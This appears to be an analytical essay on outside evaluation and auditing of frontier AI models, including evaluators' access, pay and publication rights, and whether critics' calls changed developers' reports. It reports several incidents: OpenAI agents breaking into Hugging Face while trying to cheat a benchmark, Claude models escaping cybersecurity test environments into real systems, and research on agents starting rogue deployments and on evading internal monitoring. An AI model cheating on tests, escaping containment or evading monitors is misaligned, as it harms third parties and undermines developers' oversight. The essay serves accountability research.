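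These terms are better than those the Alignment Research Center had in 2023, especially on publication, but they have gaps. The institute tested early versions of the model, and Anthropic does not say how long the institute had them. The institute's methods for making tests realistic also come partly from joint research with Anthropic.

The contractors had a narrower assignment: to get past Opus 5's safeguards against cyber misuse on a set of example tasks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that made 150 attempts at each task and failed every time.

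Trajectory Labs' success proves that the safeguards can fail, but the automated attacker's failures are only weak evidence that they hold. If its attempts were independent, its true success rate on a task could still be as high as 2% per attempt after 150 failures. Even at 1%, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What reports omit about evaluators

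Readers can judge an outside test only if they know its terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a checklist of what to disclose and applied it to 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. They gave 2 points for comprehensive information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none:

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
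| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: how evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The integrity average comes from three reports that gave minimal information and 17 that gave none. Seven reports gave minimal information about access, and none gave a full account. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

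Outside evaluators were no more open about money than developers. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero for integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, and a report could earn full marks even by explaining that nobody had reviewed the work. The zeros therefore do not mean that the evaluators had conflicts of interest.

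Staufer and colleagues based their checklist on 25 earlier papers, including the two best-known calls for a science of evaluation, by Apollo Research and by Weidinger and colleagues. They found that neither call mentioned evaluators' access, selection or pay, so neither gave developers guidance on the terms of outside testing.

### Payment, time and permission to publish

The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire fills some of these gaps, though it relies on the companies' own word. OpenAI lists METR and the US and UK government institutes as free of financial ties and, separately, of material commercial dependency. It leaves Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular off both lists, which suggests that they have some financial relationship with the company. OpenAI also gives all its evaluators free use of its models as needed, which it does not regard as a financial incentive.

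Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and says that payment never depends on their conclusions. That rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but evaluators can still hope for another contract, which they may put at risk by embarrassing the company.

Outside evaluators get little time with a model before release. The questionnaire asked for the longest continuous access that any of them had, and both recorded answers were more than two weeks but not more than three, too short for the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. One company also answered that outside tests had finished only after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff, which is too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

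Outside evaluators who test OpenAI's models after release may publish freely. Results from tests before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards. OpenAI cites a statement by METR that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review. The power to edit therefore need not distort a report, but readers can learn whether it did only if the evaluator is free to tell them.

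### A reviewer who rejected the conclusion

A reviewer can be useful without running tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated AI research in an Anthropic risk report, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic publishes these reports separately from its model reports to cover the risk from all its models together.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

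METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the reviewers had no issues with how Anthropic presented the available evidence. They recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options, and other evidence that might give earlier warning. Their complaint was therefore about weak reasoning rather than concealment. It closely resembles Stein-Perlman's, but Anthropic had agreed to work with these critics.

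METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. The Future of Life Institute recorded no independent review for any company, although METR's May review was published before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute may not have counted that review because it covered a company-wide risk report rather than the tests of one model.

### Access to internal records

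An auditor could look for what a company left out of the case it presents to reviewers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a process in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including internal use of models, information security and decision-making, because a model can cause harm before its release.

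Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They recommend that the most advanced companies soon reach the second level, where auditors get more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

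Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would gain work and influence if companies adopted the proposal. But the paper also proposes strict rules for evaluators, including compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the broadest attempt at outside testing so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust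 against attempts to stop it.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also leave the project without public notice before approving any disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

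METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

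The same trade-off affected a smaller exercise at Anthropic, in which METR (2026) looked for ways around the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff received even a redacted copy. METR published more detailed findings two months later. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had since spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities.

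### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR and Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Featured Research* dates its report to 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and classifies the work as a partnership with OpenAI.

METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the benchmark's scoring software worked rather than at stealing the answers. Nobody could have learned this from a score on the original evaluation. Unlike pre-release testers, the investigators also had the advantage of explaining something that had already happened, rather than having to guess what a model might do.

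The case is less encouraging about whether outsiders can detect an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the first outside check came from the victim. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the company could have decided whether to tell anyone else. The investigators also depended on OpenAI for records of what the agents had done.

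METR is now looking into incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's proposed method for such work includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training encouraged the behaviour.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

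The first outside evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. That makes Accenture a poor choice by the standard of an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

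The agreement with METR is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

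Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier.

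OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, as reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms for Apollo Research differ from those for METR at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | – | 4 months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models covertly subvert their developer |
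| Access | Close to an employee's | What the evaluation needs |
| Publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes conversations with employees, the most candid source of information, the hardest to use.

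thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the access depends on each project and is not equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. On the terms that thezvi quotes, the criticism is right. An evaluator who must say in advance what it needs will find it harder to come across a problem that nobody expected.

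Access to documents is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

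UA.News also reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The working conditions are similar, but METR's authority differs from a bank supervisor's because Anthropic selected METR and made the agreement voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor.

### Reasons for limiting access

Companies worry that outside reports will leak trade secrets. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the same information can be valuable to competitors and necessary for judging a risk. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture even from METR. Few safety questions require customers' names, but withholding the architecture matters more because it could affect how much a model's written reasoning reveals about what the model is doing.

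Security is a more serious reason, because outside testing can itself cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from cybersecurity test environments and entered real organisations' systems. When testers switch off a model's safeguards, the environment has to contain the model. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* explains that Anthropic had relied too heavily on that environment as a single layer of protection. The company stopped external cyber evaluations and later resumed them with new controls.

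A pause in outside testing was reasonable while Anthropic repaired the containment. But the incidents are a reason to make test environments safer, not to keep the tests in-house, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. A long halt would also leave the public relying on the developer's word about cyber capabilities just when those capabilities had proved dangerous.

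METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity, according to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute. More money would help evaluators, but the easiest source is the companies being evaluated. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. METR has kept its independence by refusing payment, but the industry needs many more evaluators and probably cannot rely on all of them to do the same.

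### Verdicts by kind of involvement

Developers now hire experts to attack a model or its safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all report doing this, and OpenAI already did so in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also all use outside suppliers' tests, at least for biology and cybersecurity.

Developers have partly adopted testing by outside bodies that use their own methods. Four of the five report some such testing, but Anthropic still runs most of its evaluations itself, and the UK institute's sections in the Opus 5 report are the only confirmed case of a developer printing an outside tester's findings verbatim. Independent review of methods and conclusions is also partly adopted, though the evidence comes from Anthropic alone, which has had METR review several of its risk reports. But Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming in biology for Opus 5 based on a comparison that no outside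 reviewer is known to have checked.

In the 2026 model reports, auditing with access to internal records remains rhetorical. METR's pilot with four companies was progress, but METR published it separately and designed it to assess companies rather than models. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI came after the reports compared here. If METR and Apollo Research publish what those agreements allow, and the next model reports include their findings, this verdict will change.

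## Whether the calls caused the changes

On most of the eleven recommendations, developers publish more in 2026 than they did in 2023, and the calls appeared in between. But developers could also have changed for their own reasons. Meta reported confidence intervals for Llama 3 before Miller's paper came out, so at least one company did not need the paper to do it.

A call caused a change if the reports would look different had nobody published the call. Nobody can rerun those years without it, but four kinds of evidence would point to influence:

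- a model report cites the call
- developers adopt an unusual detail that appears only in the call
- the change follows soon after publication
- people who write the reports say that the call influenced them

By Bayes' rule, the weight of each piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the calls had mattered than if they had not.

Suppose nine in ten developers that took Miller's advice would average several attempts at each question, and eight in ten of the others would too. Finding such averages in a report would multiply the odds that its developer took the advice by only 1.1. Now suppose a fifth of the developers that took the advice would print the correlation between two models' scores, but only one in a hundred of the others would. Finding that correlation would multiply the odds by 20. Not finding it would lower them by only about a fifth, since most developers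 that took the advice would have left it out too.

Greater length is poor evidence by this standard. Anthropic's reports include a section on model welfare, the question of whether a model might have interests of its own. That section grew from 4 pages in the November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8 in the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 in the July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, though none of the four main calls asked for it. Reports were getting longer in general, so some of the added detail about tests would probably have appeared without the calls.

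### Citations and unusual details

No developer appears to have cited STREAM in a model report. The footnotes in the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's Opus 5 report mostly cite the papers and websites that introduced the benchmarks used there. Apollo Research has a section in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, but as an outside tester.

Missing citations prove little, because a company can take advice without crediting it. The clearest acknowledgement is a November 2024 blog post in which Anthropic summarised Miller's paper, linked to Apollo Research's call and agreed that a science of evaluation “remains underdeveloped”. At least one person at the company had therefore read the call within ten months of its publication.

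McCaslin and colleagues consulted experts from AI companies, so those companies learned of STREAM's criteria early and had a chance to shape them. A report that meets one of the criteria may therefore reflect a practice the company already had in mind.

Between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI switched to the harder format of SecureBio's virology test. Reed and colleagues had criticised the earlier choice of format in October 2025. This is the best match between a published criticism and a later change in an unusual detail, and a general trend towards fuller reporting would not produce such a specific change. But SecureBio supplies the test and works with OpenAI, so its recommendation alone might have prompted the switch.

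Another possible case of influence rests on timing. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a link in its Opus 4.5 report to a new public collection of the prompts it had used. STREAM had called for this kind of detail in August, and Reed and colleagues had found it lacking in October. But the Foundation Model Transparency Index also counts published prompts, and its 2025 edition came out that same December, so the timing fits all three equally well.

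### Anthropic's record against its own advice

Miller's paper is the most likely to have had an influence, because Miller worked at Anthropic, one of the five developers. Anthropic presented the paper's recommendations as its own and encouraged other researchers to go further.

The next five reports after the paper, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Haiku 4.5, had no section on general capabilities. Anthropic put those results in the blog posts that announced the models, so that the reports could focus on safety. The Opus 4.5 report, published a year after the paper, has such a section. Anthropic said it added the section because many capability tests are relevant to safety and a single document is easier to consult, and did not give better statistics as a reason.

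That section shows how partial the adoption was. Most scores are averages over five attempts, which is in line with Miller's advice. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Opus 4.5 scored 59.27% ± 1.34% over 1,335 attempts. Anthropic does not label the ± value, but the simple formula reproduces it exactly:

SE = √(0.5927 × 0.4073 / 1,335) = 0.0134

The ± figure is therefore one standard error, calculated as if all 1,335 attempts were independent. They were not, because the model tried each of the benchmark's 89 tasks 15 times. A second result, 57.76% ± 1.05% over 2,225 attempts, uses the same formula with 25 attempts per task.

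Miller had specifically warned against this and recommended averaging the attempts at each task first. If the tasks vary evenly in difficulty, as in Miller's example, the standard error becomes:

SE = √((1/12 + 1/6 ÷ 15) / 89) = 0.033

The margin should then be about 3.3 points, more than twice the published one. Opus 4.5 scored 1.2 points above OpenAI's best result in the same table, a lead close to the published margin but well within the 3.3-point one.

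The published standard error is partly defensible, because someone who only wants to know how the score would vary if the model repeated the same 89 tasks can ignore the choice of tasks. The standard error would then be about 1.1 points, slightly below the published figure. But a company that uses the score as evidence of general skill at a command line needs the larger margin, and Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper called the underlying skill “the real object of interest”.

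Anthropic's later reports differ:

| Report | Repeated attempts | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 for most tests, 15 or 25 per task on Terminal-Bench, single runs on one search test | ± of one simple standard error on Terminal-Bench |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5 for most tests, 15 per task on Terminal-Bench, 25 on a coding test | number of attempts on Terminal-Bench, with no ± in the text |
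| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 5 for most tests | labelled 95% intervals on several charts |

The July report contains the first good match with Miller's method. For ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs a program without seeing its code, Anthropic calculated 95% intervals from the variation in scores across the 166 tasks. This treats each task as one observation, as Miller recommended. But the report came 20 months after Miller's paper, and the method is standard statistics, so a new employee with ordinary training could have introduced it.

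Anthropic's engineers had their own practical reasons to repeat tests. In the Terminal-Bench runs for Opus 4.5, containers (the isolated environments in which tasks run) ran out of memory, making up to 13% of results unreliable. Anthropic raised the memory limits. For Opus 4.6, it ran the 1,335 attempts in three batches at different times to keep temporary conditions from distorting the average. These problems would probably have led the engineers to repeat tests even if a colleague had not written about error bars.

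Developers may also have adopted recommended practices through the software they used. Anthropic noted in a 2024 post that Inspect, an open-source testing program, already calculated standard errors correctly for repeated questions. Anyone who used it could follow that recommendation without having read the paper.

The most distinctive parts of the advice appear least in Anthropic's reports. Miller suggested scoring some questions by the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, but Anthropic knew of no open-source program that did so. The text of the Opus 5 report's chapters on dangerous capabilities and safeguards also doesn't follow the company's advice on comparing two models. All of these reports came out after the paper, so they show how far Anthropic followed its own advice but not whether it would have done less without it.

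### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies, quotes its central requirement that a large developer write, publish and follow a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. When it releases such a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but the summary need not include error bars.

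The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, binds the companies that sign it. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The chapter also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible and, in many cases, to involve independent outsiders, which is close to what the critics wanted. But signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets summaries at most. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after all the reports compared here were published.

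Anthropic clearly had the law in mind by July 2026. The introduction to its Opus 5 report refers to a compliance framework that covers the California law and the EU code. The corresponding passage in the February report on Opus 4.6 deals only with rules for users.

Anthropic's reports of November 2025 and February 2026, published before and after the California law took effect in January 2026, are organised in much the same way. Both cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and outside testing. This suggests that the law confirmed the practice of fuller reporting more than it created it, though it may still have had some influence, because companies can prepare for a law before it applies.

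Thresholds also came well before these laws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first company policy to September 2023, when publication was voluntary and Apollo Research had not yet made its call. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. The idea came from METR, so outside researchers did influence developers here, but through a proposal for company policies rather than the later calls for a science of evaluation.

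Law is a more likely cause of the recent changes in those policies than the calls are. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that all five American developers had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. It also found that some still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, so even a legal duty has not led every developer to make the changes critics pressed for most.

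The calls may have changed reports partly by influencing the law. People who draft laws read research, and Apollo Research wanted lawmakers involved from the start. If critics influenced the EU's demand for valid and reproducible evaluations, they also indirectly caused any changes to reports that resulted from the code. Treating the law purely as a rival explanation would then underestimate the calls' effect.

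### Policies, testers and tests that stopped working

A company that promises to act when a model reaches a threshold has to test whether the model has reached it. Of the 12 policies compared, nine define capability thresholds and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make this second commitment, but xAI does not. These four companies also describe how they draw out those abilities in more detail than xAI does. This fits the view that a company's own policy drives its reporting, although careful companies might both make the commitment and report in more detail without one causing the other.

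Much of the outside testing happened because governments wanted access to the models and companies agreed to give it. The report on Opus 4.6, for example, has sections on work by the UK AI Security Institute and by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, which examined the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

The effect of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance is harder to assess. The forum is an industry body, so its guidance may influence members' reports or only describe what members already do. To show an effect, someone would have to find a practice that appeared in the guidance before it spread to several companies.

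The best evidence from the people who write the reports is about tests that became too easy. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had just reached most of the cut-offs it used to rule out automated AI research, and it relied partly on a survey of 18 staff instead. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said it could no longer track progress in cybersecurity with its existing tests and was investing in harder ones. The July report has two new cybersecurity benchmarks.

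Developers give saturation of the old tests as their reason for adopting new ones, and that is enough to explain the switch without the critics. New tests need a description and a rationale, because readers cannot look them up in an earlier report. Saturation therefore probably accounts for much of the longer discussion of what tests measure. It doesn't explain the error bars, which would have been just as useful on the old tests.

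Incidents have had a narrower effect. OpenAI modelled some of its tests for Astra on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 came out eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, probably too soon to reflect it. Government intervention may have added pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release in June, citing national security. A company whose product can be suspended that quickly has a strong reason to document its risk assessments, regardless of what academics have advised.

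### Companies that could read the same papers

Every company could read the calls for free, but xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral score far lower on reporting than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Publishing the calls was therefore not enough on its own to change a company's reports. The calls might still have helped companies that were already receptive to them.

The differences between developers also suggest that law alone was not enough to cause the changes. The Future of Life Institute points out that Mistral, the leading European company, came last in its index although the EU leads in AI regulation. California's law covers both xAI and Anthropic.

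Having a published safety policy better separates the companies that report tests for dangerous capabilities from those that don't. All five companies in the index whose policies appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* report such tests. The other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) do not appear there, and none of them gives details of such tests. There are 126 ways to divide nine companies into groups of five and four, so a random division would match this one 1 time in 126. But the five are also the only American companies in the index, so location, customers or contact with US and UK officials could explain the split equally well.

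xAI complicates the pattern. It has a policy that relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, yet the institute found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. A policy on paper evidently doesn't guarantee a good report.

### Late and thinner reports

If the calls had steadily raised standards, reports should have improved from one release to the next. In 2025, several were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's first card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

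OpenAI's reasoning for GPT-4.1 has since become more common. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biological research that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged the two models comparable outside biology and did not repeat those results. That is reasonable for a specialised product offered only to approved organisations, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the further training changed nothing else important.

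Anthropic has made the practice a general rule. It may leave out expensive studies for models that do not push the frontier, and say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. The effect on its biology chapters is large:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of how much the model helps people | 1 | 2 | 0 |
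| Expert red-teaming by or for Anthropic | yes | yes | no |
| Red-teaming with CAISI | yes | yes | no |

Anthropic still ran studies with people for Mythos 5, its stronger model, but relied on a ranking of models to decide that Opus 5 needed no such trial. An earlier result shows the risk of inferring what a trial would find. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 outperformed Opus 4.5 across its biology tasks. In a trial with experts, however, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful, and the participants' plans contained slightly more critical errors. Although the difference may have been chance, the trial did not confirm the ranking from the other tests.

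Haste is also affecting the tests. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. It thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. It also warned that teams with little time may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but in a more mature science, developers would not use a model to debug its own tests or analyse the results.

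### Changes after release

Even a careful report can become out of date, because a developer can change a model's training, safety filters or standing instructions without changing its public name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change silent if it materially affects users and the company does not disclose it.

They scored nine companies, including all five developers compared here, on whether outsiders could detect such changes. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, and all nine offer dated or numbered model versions. But none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety report. Only two publish a central list of which dated version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for instance, has used one model name since May 2024 while replacing the version behind it several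 times.

The average score was 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's long safety report on Muse Spark added little to its score because the scoring gives points for linking a report to the product in use. Abraham and Bucknall found that six companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which might discourage outsiders from checking for themselves.

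One person did the scoring from public information, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure how hard a silent change would be to detect, not how often companies make one. They still show that naming the tested version has limited value, because a reader learns which model the results belong to but cannot confirm that it is the one now in use.

### How strong the causal case is

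The evidence that Miller's paper influenced Anthropic's statistical reporting is weak to moderate. Anthropic publicly endorsed the paper's advice, and its later reports follow some of it. But the closest match to that advice came late, and a year after the paper Anthropic still published a standard error of the kind Miller had warned against. The evidence for influence on the other developers is very weak, since Meta's statistical reporting began before the paper and nothing links Google DeepMind's intervals to it.

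The case that the calls changed reporting on elicitation is weak. Anthropic's collection of prompts appeared at the right time, and McCaslin and colleagues consulted people at AI companies while writing STREAM. But company policies already called for strong elicitation, and once agents arrived, developers had to choose tools and limits, which they could then report.

The calls explain some changes in construct justification better than others. Critics, most likely SecureBio, quite plausibly contributed to OpenAI's switch to the harder virology format. Saturation of older tests explains the new tests better than criticism does, and company policies explain why developers connect those tests to threats and thresholds.

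The case that the calls caused the changes is weakest for third-party testing. The two best-known calls set out no terms for outside testing that developers could copy, so the reports contain no distinctive detail that could be traced to either call. Government testers and a practice that OpenAI had already begun in 2023 account for most of the outside testing in the reports.
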